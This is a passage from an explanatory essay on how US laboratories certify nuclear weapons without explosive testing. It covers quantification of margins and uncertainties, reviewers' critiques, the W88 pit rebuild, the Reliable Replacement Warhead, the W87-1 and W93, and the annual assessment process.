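Los Alamos tends to start from the stages and ask what must be true at each one, while Livermore tends to start from possible faults, such as corroded metal or cracked explosive, and ask what each would do. Each approach ought to provide a check on the other, since any fault that matters should change some quantity that has a gate. In 2005 JASON was still asking the laboratories to work out how their gates and failure modes were related.

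Raboin advises designers to calculate each ratio for the worst conditions the weapon must withstand, which are usually "old and cold". The W80 failed in the cold after passing its other tests, so averaging over likely conditions would have hidden the failure.

### Gates and cliffs

Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a gasoline engine, in which a spark ignites the fuel in a cylinder. If the spark has too little energy, the fuel doesn't burn. If it has plenty, the fuel burns, and a stronger spark changes almost nothing that happens afterward. Between the two is the cliff, a narrow range of spark energies where the result changes very quickly. The gate is the range above the cliff.

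Engineers usually estimate the effect of an error by assuming that the output changes in proportion to the input:

change in output ≈ slope × change in input

Suppose, in invented units, that the spark has an energy of 14, the fuel needs 10 to light, and the engine's output is 100. Near 14, each extra unit of spark energy adds only 0.1 to the output. The formula then predicts that a spark 5 units weaker would lower the output by 0.5, to 99.5. But a spark of 9 would not light the fuel, so the output would be close to zero.

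The formula fails because it assumes that the slope at 14 holds down to 9. Adding terms for how the slope changes can often improve such an estimate, but measurements near 14 contain almost no sign of the cliff at 10. Designers therefore have to find where the cliff is and how far their design is from it.

*Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space* (Katz, 2018) works through a simple mathematical model of ignition. Burning heats the gas and speeds up the reaction, while the burning region spreads out and cools. Below a critical starting temperature, the gas spreads out before much of it burns, and above that temperature nearly all of it burns. Katz calculated how sensitive the output was to other quantities, such as the reaction rate and the speed of spreading. The output was most sensitive to all of them near the cliff at the critical temperature.

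So if a design is near a cliff, its designer has to worry about every quantity that affects the result, including some that nobody has recognized. Errors in those quantities do little harm if the design is far from the cliff. Large margins therefore protect against some errors that designers haven't identified, which is probably the best argument for them.

Large margins can add weight, material or expense, however, and Katz notes that attempts to save on these often push a design toward a cliff. For example, Los Alamos designed the W88 submarine warhead to give a high yield for its weight, which left the primary with a small margin even in the best of circumstances, according to *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 review.

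Testing is also less informative near a cliff if the results there vary at random. Katz estimates that it might take 50 to 100 tests to establish a range containing 95 percent of such results. Weapon designers usually had fewer than ten tests for each design.

### One device, three ratios

The ratio depends on some choices that can seem minor. Suppose designers estimate a quantity at 14, give or take 1.5, and its threshold at 10, give or take 1. The margin is 4, but there are at least two ways to combine the uncertainties.

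Goodwin and Juzaitis add the two uncertainties, which gives U = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and a ratio of 1.6. The sum allows for both errors being as bad as possible at once. Even then, the quantity would be 12.5 and the threshold 11, so the device would still work.

Raboin combines them as a root sum of squares:

U = √(1.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.8

Using the root sum of squares raises the ratio to 2.2. This is reasonable if the two errors are independent, because independent errors are seldom both large in the harmful direction. But if designers calculated the quantity and the threshold with the same code, a flaw in that code could affect both, and the root sum of squares might make U too small.

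Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after U is also subtracted. If the uncertainties are added, U is 2.5, so M is 14 − 10 − 2.5 = 1.5 and M/U is 0.6.

| Convention | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the uncertainties | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Root sum of squares | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Add the uncertainties, then subtract U from the margin | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

All three rows describe the same device. For a given U, JASON's ratio is exactly 1 lower than the ordinary one, so it has to be above 0, rather than above 1, for a device to pass. Anyone who compared ratios without checking which definition was used could reject a good weapon or accept a bad one.

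It is also hard to decide what ratio is high enough. Goodwin and Juzaitis wanted the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly", but GAO pointed out that they never defined the word. Ten years later, Raboin treated a ratio above 3 as grounds for high confidence. For a ratio below 2, Raboin had less confidence and recommended more detailed study, because a revised estimate could bring the ratio below 1.

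### Acting on a low ratio

JASON's briefings in 2004 covered several weapon types, and most of the known failure modes had ratios between 2 and 10. If the panel was using its own definition, these would be 3 to 11 in the ordinary one. At least one part of one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio. The laboratory planned a design change that would raise it to a high value but slightly lower the ratio for another part.

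On the W88, Los Alamos used QMU to choose two changes that it expected to widen the primary's margin. The analysis also allowed the laboratory to close a nine-year investigation of a suspected defect. The National Academies committee thought the ratio was most useful for following one weapon over time. Designers can, for example, calculate how the ratio falls as the primary's boost gas ages and use the result to decide when to replace the gas bottle.

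Widening a margin can backfire, though, because the change may take the weapon further from anything designers have tested. Suppose a modification raises the quantity in the example from 14 to 15 but also raises its uncertainty from 1.5 to 2.5. The margin grows to 5, but the sum of the uncertainties grows to 3.5, so the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. Eardley and colleagues complained that the people who briefed them seemed to assume that margins and uncertainties could be studied separately.

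### How often a given ratio means failure

Designers cannot turn a ratio into a probability of failure unless they know what U means. If U is the largest error that could occur, any ratio above 1 (in the ordinary definition) rules out failure at that gate. *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems* (Wallstrom, 2013) interprets the original version of QMU this way. But it is difficult to know that no larger error is possible.

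If U is only a typical error, the probability of failure depends on how quickly larger errors become rare. Statisticians often assume that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, in which very large errors almost never happen. A Lorentzian distribution also has a single peak, but its tails are much longer, so very large errors are more likely.

Suppose that the estimate lies three U above the threshold. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of U, the true value will be below the threshold 0.13 percent of the time. If they are Lorentzian with a half-width of U, meaning that half of all errors are smaller than U, the probability is

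1/2 − arctan(3)/π ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent.

| M/U | Chance of failure, Gaussian errors | Chance of failure, Lorentzian errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% |
| 5 | less than 0.0001% | 6% |
| 10 | practically zero | 3% |

If the errors were Lorentzian, the ratio would have to exceed 200 to make failure as rare as a ratio of 3 does with Gaussian errors. The Lorentzian is an extreme case, and real errors in a weapon may not follow either curve. Eardley and colleagues describe long tails as the chance that something is "broken". Leaving a part out is an error in the tail, far from the small errors near the middle of the curve, such as making a part slightly too thin.

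The laboratories do not have enough data on the nuclear parts to measure the tails of the distribution of possible results. Some people proposed calculating the whole distribution by running the codes with many different inputs. The National Academies committee found that the examples it saw treated every input value within a chosen range as equally likely, an assumption that partly determined the shape of the result. Varying more inputs would almost certainly have widened the distribution. Raboin thinks it is a mistake to put too much effort into predicting the tails and prefers a deliberately generous estimate of U.

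Mathematicians have looked for limits that hold whatever the distribution. McDiarmid's inequality provides one for a system with independent inputs, each of which can vary only within a fixed range. Wallstrom showed that it helps only if many inputs contribute to the uncertainty. To estimate how many effectively do, designers add up the largest change that each input can cause, square the total, and divide by the sum of the squared changes. If one input can change the output by 6 and four others by 1 each, the answer is

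(6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² / (36 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.5

If the chance of failure must be at most 0.5 percent, McDiarmid's inequality can improve on allowing for the worst possible result only when the effective number is above 10.6. In the models Wallstrom examined, that number was often only three or four.

### Some weapons fail, or all of them

Two weapon types can have the same chance of failure for different reasons. The National Academies committee described two hypothetical cases. In one, designers understand the physics well, but loose manufacturing makes the weapons vary, so 90 percent of them will work and 10 percent will fail. In the other, the weapons are nearly identical, but designers are unsure about the properties of a material. They are 90 percent confident that every weapon will work, and there is a 10 percent chance that every weapon will fail.

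A single weapon has a 90 percent chance of working in both scenarios. The difference appears when the military uses more than one:

| Weapons used | Chance that at least one works, if 10% are faulty | Chance that at least one works, if all work or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |

Out of 100 weapons, about 90 would work in the first case. In the second, either 100 would work or none would.

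The remedies differ too. A factory can reduce variation by tightening its tolerances, and spare weapons can make up for the defects that remain. Neither helps if designers are wrong about the material, but better experiments might. A single nuclear test would settle whether all the weapons work or none do, but if 10 percent are faulty, designers would learn little from it about the others. This may be partly why people disagree so strongly about the value of testing, since one side may be thinking of scattered defects and the other of a shared mistake.

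Statisticians call variation between devices aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Most real weapons involve both, and a single U combines them. The committee wanted the laboratories to try reporting a "probability of frequency", the probability that a given fraction of the weapons will work.

Sandia's specialists had a similar objection to relying on a few ratios. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, insist that QMU is a method and "not a number or a set of numbers". They want decision makers to see the best estimate together with its uncertainty, and to know how much of it comes from variation and how much from ignorance, none of which can be read from a ratio of 3 alone.

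### From separate gates to a whole weapon

A weapon has to pass every gate, so it may be doubtful even if each gate's ratio is fairly good. Suppose an explosion has 20 gates, each with a ratio of 2.2 and Gaussian errors. The chance of passing any given gate is about 98.6 percent, but the chance of passing all 20 is only 0.986²⁰, or about 75 percent. If every ratio were 3, the chance of passing all 20 would be about 97 percent.

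This calculation treats the gates as independent, but in a weapon they affect one another. A stage that barely works may pass less energy to the next stage and so reduce its margin. JASON warned that the simple version of QMU loses this information because it treats narrow and comfortable passes the same. The panel suggested that designers could sometimes carry the actual values from each gate to the next, but admitted that this undermines the idea of a gate. Ideally, the National Academies committee wrote, designers would simulate the complete explosion many times with different inputs. They would then need no rule for combining gates, but every run would leave out any process the codes don't include.

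In 2004 NNSA's Science Council reported that it had seen no method, even in principle, for combining the margins and uncertainties into an overall probability that the nuclear package would work. Officials at Livermore and Los Alamos told GAO that they do not try to calculate one. They check that the margin exceeds the uncertainty for each critical factor.

This restraint has a precedent. Raboin writes that the weapons program once reported a statistical confidence level to the military along with each weapon's reliability, but stopped in the mid-1960s. According to an account Raboin quotes, officials wanted "to avoid implying that uncertainties in judgments had also been measured".

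### What the reviewers found

The outside reviews between 2005 and 2009 supported QMU but criticized how the laboratories were using it. JASON called it "highly promising" in 2005 but found that people at the laboratories disagreed about what it was, including whether statistics was central to it. Some younger designers feared an endless search for precise answers to badly posed questions. The panel concluded that QMU was a management tool for connecting research to the problems of particular weapons, and asked the two laboratories' weapons directors to write an authoritative definition.

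GAO found in 2006 that the disagreements affected actual weapons. Livermore had calculated a single ratio for an important failure mode of the W80. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate one for the W76, a submarine missile warhead, partly because the military might think the method was more formal than it was. Livermore and Los Alamos officials said that Sandia did not really "do" QMU, because it could test its parts hundreds of times. Sandia replied that it could not afford enough tests of every part, or test any of them in a nuclear explosion, and that it had been using its own version of QMU for years.

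NNSA had also announced that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show GAO how they had measured this. The agency answered that the laboratories were already using the method effectively, and defended their different approaches as complementary. Independent methods can expose each other's errors only if somebody compares the results. Three years later, the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, another chapter of the 2009 review, reported no organized attempt to compare them.

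That chapter also lists how the laboratories' definitions differed in the 2007 annual assessment. Livermore set U at one standard deviation and Los Alamos at two. For the example device, with the errors combined as a root sum of squares, Livermore would report a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 2.2 and Los Alamos 1.1. Los Alamos considered a primary strong enough if the weapon reached more than 80 percent of its total yield, while Livermore required more than 90 percent.

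The National Research Council still judged QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and recommended that the laboratories use it more. As of 2007, the laboratories had explicitly applied it to only one measure for each warhead: whether the primary would produce enough energy to set off the secondary. A Sandia representative described that laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized".

By 2013 Livermore was extending the method from the nuclear package as a whole to its individual parts, according to Raboin. Most of the improvement in the ratios for older weapons had come from better knowledge of the uncertainties, while designers of refurbished weapons had deliberately widened the margins. Sandia added the credibility of the analysis as a fourth element, beside the threshold, the margin and the uncertainty. But Schroeder notes in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* that there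 was still no formal process for judging that credibility.

### Failure modes that nobody listed

Designers can calculate a ratio only for a failure mode that someone has put on the watch list. A large margin protects a weapon from unexpected errors at a known cliff, but not from a different cliff. For example, an engineer who studies only an engine's spark could calculate a ratio of 10 even though the fuel line is about to crack.

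Before QMU existed, seven weapon systems turned out to share an unexpected sensitivity to radioactive aging. A watch list drawn up when those weapons entered service would presumably have omitted this sensitivity, and the ratios of margin to uncertainty for everything on the list could still have been excellent.

Raboin distinguishes errors in an estimate, unrecognized sources of uncertainty, and unrecognized failure modes, and calls the last the most serious. A generous U can make up for the first two. The National Research Council warned that applying QMU blindly could even hide a failure mechanism. A laboratory might raise one margin and report a better ratio, but cause a problem elsewhere. For example, a change that made a weapon's yield more certain could make the weapon less safe in an accident.

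According to the National Research Council, an ideal QMU would not be complete until the laboratories had identified and included every failure mode. No one can tell when a list of failure modes is complete. Goodwin and Juzaitis relied on outside advisers and red teams to look for omissions, which makes them less likely but cannot rule them out.

JASON was less troubled by this. The panel thought that designers as a group understood nearly everything in nuclear weapon design, at least qualitatively. It also objected that people could use "unknown unknowns" to reject anything short of renewed testing. That objection is fair, since no evidence could answer such an argument, but the designers of the seven systems had also thought they understood their weapons.

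The panel proposed a cruder check that does not depend on a list. It suggested counting the American nuclear tests in which a device surprised the experts by missing its predicted yield or by producing a nuclear explosion when it was not supposed to. From informal conversations at the laboratories, the panel estimated about 24 such surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent. This figure includes mistakes of every kind, even those nobody had anticipated. For comparison, the panel recalled that NASA had once put the chance of a fatal space shuttle crash at one in 100,000, while the actual rate was between 1 and 2 percent.

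Nobody had checked the count of 24 against the test records, and the panel recommended that a historian do so. The rate also depends on whether one counts tests or designs. Miller and colleagues found that a third of the designs deployed after 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve later problems, a rate far higher than the 2 percent for tests. But JASON expected its figure to overstate the risk for today's weapons, because designers had tested and analyzed them more carefully than earlier ones.

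The panel considered 2 percent acceptable because it was smaller than the uncertainty in the missiles and command systems that a weapon depends on. That comparison overlooks how many weapons each kind of failure could affect. When a missile fails, usually only its own warheads are lost, but if the experts have misjudged a design, every weapon of that type could fail.

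## How far a weapon can depart from what was tested

A ratio of margin to uncertainty depends on calculations, and designers have most reason to trust those calculations for weapons that closely resemble ones they have exploded. But every life extension program changes the weapon, some much more than others. Engineers can replace the parts around the nuclear stages, reuse nuclear parts from another tested weapon, make new nuclear parts to an old design, or design a new weapon. The table lists these choices roughly in order of how far they depart from a tested weapon.

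| Choice | Evidence that carries over | What the laboratory must argue afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbish, keeping the nuclear parts | Nuclear tests of this weapon | The replaced parts still give the nuclear stages what they need |
| Reuse nuclear parts from another weapon | Nuclear tests of those parts in their original weapon | The parts work together in their new surroundings |
| Make new nuclear parts to the old design | Nuclear tests of the design | Parts from a new factory behave like parts from the old one |
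| Build a new design | Nuclear tests of similar designs | The resemblance is close enough, and new features have not added new ways to fail |

### Refurbishing the original weapon

Technicians have always replaced short-lived parts such as batteries. Drell, Jeanloz and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *Remanufacture* that once the United States stopped building new weapons, every other part became a candidate for replacement too. They objected to planning replacements around a "design life" of 20 or 25 years, because nobody had asked the designers for a weapon that would go bad at that age. They wanted parts replaced when surveillance showed deterioration, which also avoids changing a weapon unnecessarily.

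Livermore's refurbishment of the W87 missile warhead was the first of these programs. Engineers strengthened the warhead's structure but had to keep the old pits, because the country was not making new ones. The laboratory certified the refurbished warhead around 2000.

Los Alamos later certified the W76-1, a refurbished submarine missile warhead, also without a nuclear test. A warhead's nonnuclear parts include electronics that may have to survive radiation from other nuclear explosions. In the 1980s, the laboratories checked this for the W88 with five underground nuclear tests. For the W76-1, according to Sandia Lab News (2009), engineers instead relied on a research reactor, other experimental facilities and a large amount of simulation.

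NNSA finished refurbishing two versions of the B61 bomb on schedule in November 2008, but GAO found that the bombs did not meet all the program's objectives. NNSA had kept to the schedule partly by dropping or changing some objectives, and partly by taking a critical component from decommissioned B61s instead of making a new one. Reusing the component probably kept the bombs closer to the tested design than a new one would have.

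### Reusing parts from other weapons

In NNSA's terms, "reuse" means putting a surplus pit or secondary from one type of weapon into another. Its main attraction is that it allows improvements that refurbishment cannot. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) concluded that reuse would be enough to add all the proposed safety and security features to bombs and other weapons carried by aircraft. For missile warheads, adding any of these features inside the nuclear package would require reuse or a replacement design.

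A primary and a secondary that have each worked in nuclear tests may not work together. Suppose a primary delivers 14 units of energy and its original secondary needs 10, which leaves a margin of 4. If designers pair the primary with a secondary that needs 12, the margin falls to 2, although nothing is wrong with either part. The old tests still help designers estimate how much energy the primary delivers and how much the new secondary needs, but no test has shown the two parts operating in sequence.

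JASON also found that certifying some reuse or replacement options would require a better understanding of boosting, one of the processes the simulation codes model least well.

### Remaking the W88's pit

Los Alamos had to start making W88 pits because surveillance was using them up, and Rocky Flats had closed before it made enough spares. In 1996 the Department of Energy assigned Los Alamos to reproduce the pit.

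The design was the same, but the factory, equipment and workers were different, so the laboratory had to show that these changes did not matter. According to NNSA (2007), more than 900 people developed and qualified 100 production processes. They compared the new pits with the old design using small plutonium experiments, statistical analysis, computer codes and data from past nuclear tests. Livermore helped inspect the pits and reviewed the work.

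Los Alamos completed the first pit for the stockpile in July 2007, and in September NNSA announced that it had accepted a W88 containing one. The W88 was probably a hard case for certification without explosive tests, because its primary has a small margin. NNSA said the new pit would perform as well as the original, but nobody has exploded one to check. The certification therefore shows that the experts could agree the new pit was equivalent, but it doesn't show that they were right.

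The effort took over a decade. In 2007 NNSA expected Los Alamos to be able to make 30 to 50 pits a year by 2012 to 2014, but the laboratory made only 31 in total.

In NNSA's *Rebuilt W88 Warhead Formally Accepted For Use In U.S. Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (2007), the agency's head, Thomas D'Agostino, used the rebuild's success to argue for NNSA's proposal to design a new warhead. He said that as the country extended the lives of its existing warheads, they would "move further and further from the original tested designs", making each replacement harder to judge.

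### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

Congress started the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) program in 2004. Older missile warheads had small margins because the military had demanded high yield at low weight. The military relaxed that demand for the RRW, so designers could make the margins larger. NNSA also wanted the warhead to be safer, more secure and easier to build, and expected to certify it without a nuclear test.

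Livermore and Los Alamos submitted competing designs, and NNSA chose Livermore's in March 2007. The physicist Hafemeister described Livermore's design as more cautious, based on one that had undergone nuclear testing. The Los Alamos design was more creative but had never been tested.

Supporters and critics of the RRW both worried about moving too far from tested weapons. Supporters thought many small replacements in the old warheads would eventually add up to too large a change, while critics thought a new design would be too large a change from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) records a third view, that refurbished warheads would become so weakly linked to tested designs that only nuclear testing could maintain confidence in them.

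### When a larger margin is worth the change

The case for the RRW depends on how much margin a change adds compared with how much uncertainty it adds. If a weapon has margin M and uncertainty U, and a change adds m to the margin and u to the uncertainty, the ratio improves only if

(M + m) / (U + u) > M / U

which simplifies to

m / u > M / U

So the better a weapon's ratio already is, the more margin each extra unit of uncertainty has to buy. Suppose that a change adds 2 to the margin and 1 to the uncertainty:

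| Weapon | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin (M = 4, U = 2.5) | 1.6 | 6 / 3.5 ≈ 1.7 |
| Large margin (M = 10, U = 2.5) | 4.0 | 12 / 3.5 ≈ 3.4 |

The change slightly improves the first weapon and makes the second worse. This fits NNSA's decision to start the RRW program with a missile warhead rather than a heavy bomb, which usually already has more margin.

But a small error in estimating the added uncertainty can erase the benefit to the first weapon. If designers think the change adds 1 to the uncertainty and it actually adds 1.5, the ratio becomes 6/4, or 1.5, which is lower than before. Designers are most likely to make this mistake far from their test data, where the codes are less reliable.

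Drell and colleagues were optimistic about this trade, writing in 1999 that larger margins could partly, and perhaps entirely, make up for unknown effects of aging or remanufacture. That is most plausible for changes that do not alter the nuclear parts, such as adjusting the boost gas. A new design also brings new parts and features, each of which may fail in its own way.

### Could the laboratories have certified it?

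In the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, part of the 2009 review, the committee thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a nuclear test if it was "close" enough to designs they had tested. The laboratories would need to understand the physics well, show that the new design resembled successful ones in the ways that mattered, and fill any gaps with experiments. The committee strongly preferred a design that lay between two tested designs to one outside the range of tested designs.

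But the laboratories had no accepted way to measure closeness. The committee suggested adapting a statistical measure such as the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a new case with the pattern in earlier ones. For two quantities x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its average, the distance d is given by

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between them. Suppose that the two quantities usually rose together in the tested designs, with a correlation of 0.8. One new design is one standard deviation above average in both. Another is one above average in x and one below in y.

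| New design | x | y | Distance from the tested designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Breaks the pattern | 1 | −1 | 3.2 |

The second design is about three times as far from past experience as the first, because hardly any tested design combined a high x with a low y. Checking each quantity separately would make the two designs look equally close.

This would be useful but incomplete. The formula does not account for where the cliffs are, and the committee stressed that changes should move a design away from them. The formula also has no scale for a feature that no tested design had.

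The committee's most useful recommendation seems to be checking any definition of "close enough" against past faults and their repairs. For example, if the W52's change of explosive would have met a definition, nobody should rely on that definition to approve a new warhead.

Livermore's experimental plan also worried the committee. It had a few important experiments and assumed they would succeed, which left little room to investigate a surprise. The committee suggested adding an experiment that should produce abnormal behavior, to see whether it did. A code that correctly predicts a failure gives better evidence about where performance drops sharply than one that has only predicted successes.

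### The Hiroshima bomb

The committee cited the bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 as historical evidence that a new design can work without a test. The United States had never conducted a nuclear test of that design, but the designers still predicted its yield to within a factor of two.

They could go without a test because the bomb's mechanism was relatively simple. The same laboratory was less confident in the more complicated plutonium bomb, so it tested one at the Trinity site in New Mexico before the attack on Nagasaki.

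This lesson applies less well to modern weapons. An error of a factor of two mattered little when any very large explosion would serve the purpose. But if designers expected a modern weapon's primary to produce 14 units of energy and the secondary needed 10, the same error could leave only 7, and the secondary would fail. Modern missile warheads are also much more complicated, and the military requires far more precise predictions of their yield.

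One success also does not show how often such confidence is justified. The designers of the W52 and W80 were confident too, and they had much more data. The Hiroshima bomb supports making a weapon simple and giving it a large margin, which was part of the reasoning behind the RRW, but it gives little support to certifying a complicated design based on calculations.

### Why Congress stopped funding it

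JASON reviewed Livermore's design in 2007 and said certification was "not yet assured". The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* reports that the panel wanted NNSA to resolve uncertainties about manufacturing and performance. Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007) quotes the panel's conclusion that the certification plan "needs further development", including new experiments and a better understanding of how their results relate to the old nuclear tests.

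NNSA announced the same review under the headline *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007). D'Agostino said the panel felt the agency was "on the right track". This reading was generous but not false. JASON had said that the existing plan was not enough to achieve certification without a test, but it had not ruled out such certification.

The doubts about certification were only one reason the program ended. The Arms Control Association's *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead* says NNSA had expanded the program well beyond what Congress intended, into a series of new warheads, and that this added cost and political and technical risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) reports that other opponents saw no military need for new weapons. Congress denied funding in 2008, and the Obama administration called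 for work to stop in 2009.

Congress did keep one part of the argument when it told NNSA to start a program on "advanced certification", which would strengthen outside review, improve the codes and explore possible failure modes. The National Academies committee believed Congress meant the program to help with existing weapons too.

### Whether small changes add up

The RRW's supporters were right that small changes could add up, but the total depends on whether the changes push in the same direction. Suppose a weapon has a margin of 4, and engineers replace 20 parts, each of which shifts the critical quantity by 0.2. If the direction of each shift is random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9. If they all reduce the quantity, the total is 4 and the margin is gone.

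NNSA asked JASON to study whether this was happening. In 2009 the panel found that accumulated changes had not increased the risk to certification, and it judged that similar programs could extend the warheads' lives for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". This contradicted the argument that the old warheads were drifting too far from the tests.

Lewis, an arms control scholar, wrote that this should "drive a stake through the heart of the RRW" and of warhead replacement in general. JASON's summary supports the claim about the RRW better than the claim about replacement in general. The panel removed an important reason for replacing the warheads, but it did not say that replacement was always riskier. It found that how hard a weapon is to certify depends on its design details, margins and uncertainties, "not simply on" whether engineers refurbish, reuse or replace. A modest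 new design with large margins might be easier to certify than an ambitious refurbishment.

The panel's confidence depended on surveillance, which it warned was becoming inadequate. Without surveillance, nobody would know how the changes were affecting the weapons. NNSA said, in a statement reported by Lobsenz, that the public summary gave a different impression of some findings than the full classified report did, and that the full report endorsed judging each weapon case by case. Readers without access to the classified report cannot settle that dispute, but the public summary also recommended judging weapons by their details.

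### The W87-1 and W93

The United States is developing two warheads that depart further from tested designs than most earlier refurbishments did. One, the W87-1, will replace the aging W78 on a new land-based missile, Sentinel. NNSA (2023) says the W87-1 will use "previously tested nuclear components" with safer explosives and new safety features. It also says the laboratories will certify the warhead without an underground nuclear test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) reports that it is testing full systems and running hundreds of smaller experiments to check its models. NNSA also wanted data from its instruments for subcritical experiments, which have been delayed.

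The phrase "previously tested" applies more securely to a component's design than to the component itself. The W87-1 will have newly made pits, and NNSA (2024) accepted the first of them on 1 October 2024. The Cipher Brief's *As America’s Nuclear Arsenal Upgrades, Usual Testing is Scrapped* reports that Livermore has also invented a substitute for a toxic material in the old weapons and a new process for making parts from it. Each of these changes needs its own argument that the new part will behave like the tested one. The W88 pit is a precedent for the new pits, but in that case Los Alamos was trying to reproduce one part of an otherwise familiar weapon.

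According to Liang, Trump administration officials said in 2026 that Los Alamos could make 100 pits by 2028. That is more than three times as many as it made between 2007 and 2011. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to go faster. Haste could also weaken certification, because the claim that a new pit matches a tested one depends on careful control of how the new pit is made.

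The W93, a Los Alamos design for submarine missiles, is further from deployment. Work began in 2020, and the Navy expects to start fielding it in the mid-2030s. *Full ahead for the W93* (Spivey, 2025) describes a design that uses previously tested nuclear components with modern manufacturing methods and advanced materials. Energy Department officials told Congress in April 2024 that they would build it without nuclear testing (The Washington Times, 2024). On 24 September 2026, the Navy announced that the program had entered engineering and manufacturing development, in which engineers finish the design for production and show that factories can make it. *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (Seapower Magazine, 2026) calls the warhead and its reentry body the first such program the country has started in nearly four decades.

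Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) argues that weapons the country cannot test may lower confidence in the stockpile, or that doubts about them may lead it to resume testing. The group treats the new warheads as new designs, while NNSA emphasizes their tested components. Both descriptions are partly accurate, and the public record does not show how closely the complete W87-1 or W93 resembles any weapon the laboratories exploded. If the military still had older warheads it trusted, a doubt about the W93 would create less pressure to resume testing. That pressure would grow as the country retired the older warheads.

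In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA head Williams (2026) calls for new types of weapon beyond those already planned, and for developing them much faster with the help of AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* identifies three possible new weapons in the 2026 budget request, one of which is probably a bomb for attacking buried targets.

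Williams's example of faster development is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that scientists designed with AI and built partly by 3D printing. Engineers can fly such a vehicle, find its faults and build a better one. They cannot do this with a primary, so Aires Tide is a poor guide to how quickly the laboratories could certify a new nuclear design. The W88 pit, one part of a tested weapon, is a better guide, and copying it took more than ten years.

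## Reviewing the evidence each year and deciding whether to test

Every year, officials must decide whether the evidence from inspections, codes and experiments still supports each warhead in the stockpile. Congress has required this since the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The current rules, in the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, assign the job to the heads of the three laboratories and the commander of Strategic Command, the military headquarters in charge of nuclear forces. Each official judges the safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness of the weapon types they are directly responsible for.

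### From the red team to the President

Each laboratory director must set up a red team, with experts from both of the other laboratories, to review and challenge the assessment. The red team gives its findings to that director, not to the President or Congress, and the director must summarize and discuss them in the yearly report. A director could therefore play down a criticism, although the critics work for two other directors who are writing their own reports at the same time.

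A red team examines an argument that somebody else has made. The law also provides for "dual validation teams", which start again from the data. Experts from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead get all the surveillance and nuclear test data for every weapon type, and do their own calculations and experiments. This check is much more demanding, because people who redo a calculation can find errors that people who only read it would miss. The law requires red teams, but it lets the head of NNSA decide whether to set up dual validation teams.

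The reports then have to reach the President and Congress by fixed dates:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December | The laboratory heads and the commander | Report to the Secretary of Energy or Defense, and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments |
| 1 February | The two Secretaries | Send every report to the President, with their own conclusions |
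| 15 March | The President | Forward everything to Congress, with any comments |
| 30 March | The laboratory heads and the commander | Brief the defense committees, if the President has not forwarded the reports |

The Secretaries may add comments, but they have to pass on each report "without change". The reports for 2026 were due on 1 December, so the President should have them by 1 February 2027.

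Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, a laboratory head who finds a problem that significantly affects confidence in a weapon must tell NNSA as soon as practicable, rather than wait for the yearly report. NNSA then has ten days to send the laboratory head's report to the President, the two Secretaries and the defense committees.

### How a director would ask for a test

Each yearly report has to answer three questions about testing:

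1. Are any underground nuclear tests necessary to resolve a problem that the assessment has identified? If so, the official must name the tests and explain why nothing else would work.
2. Would any other tests, while not necessary, have value in resolving such a problem?
3. Is the country ready to carry out these tests if the President orders them?

The National Academies describe the directors' letters as giving an opinion on whether testing needs to resume in the following year. An official who says in public that no test is necessary may still have listed several useful tests in a report. Outsiders can't tell, because the law requires these reports to go to the President and Congress in classified form.

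The first two questions also concern only problems that somebody has found. A director who suspected that the codes were missing something, but couldn't identify a particular fault, would have no obvious place to ask for a test. The nearest is a clause that requires officials to discuss anything that makes it harder to judge the weapons accurately, where a director could cite the lack of nuclear tests.

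The President decides whether to test. A director's request does not oblige the President to order a test, and the President may order one that no director has requested. Congress prohibited underground tests after September 1996, but the prohibition would end if a foreign state tested after that date. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. Read literally, the law has not prohibited American tests since 1998.

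### Laboratories that assess their own designs

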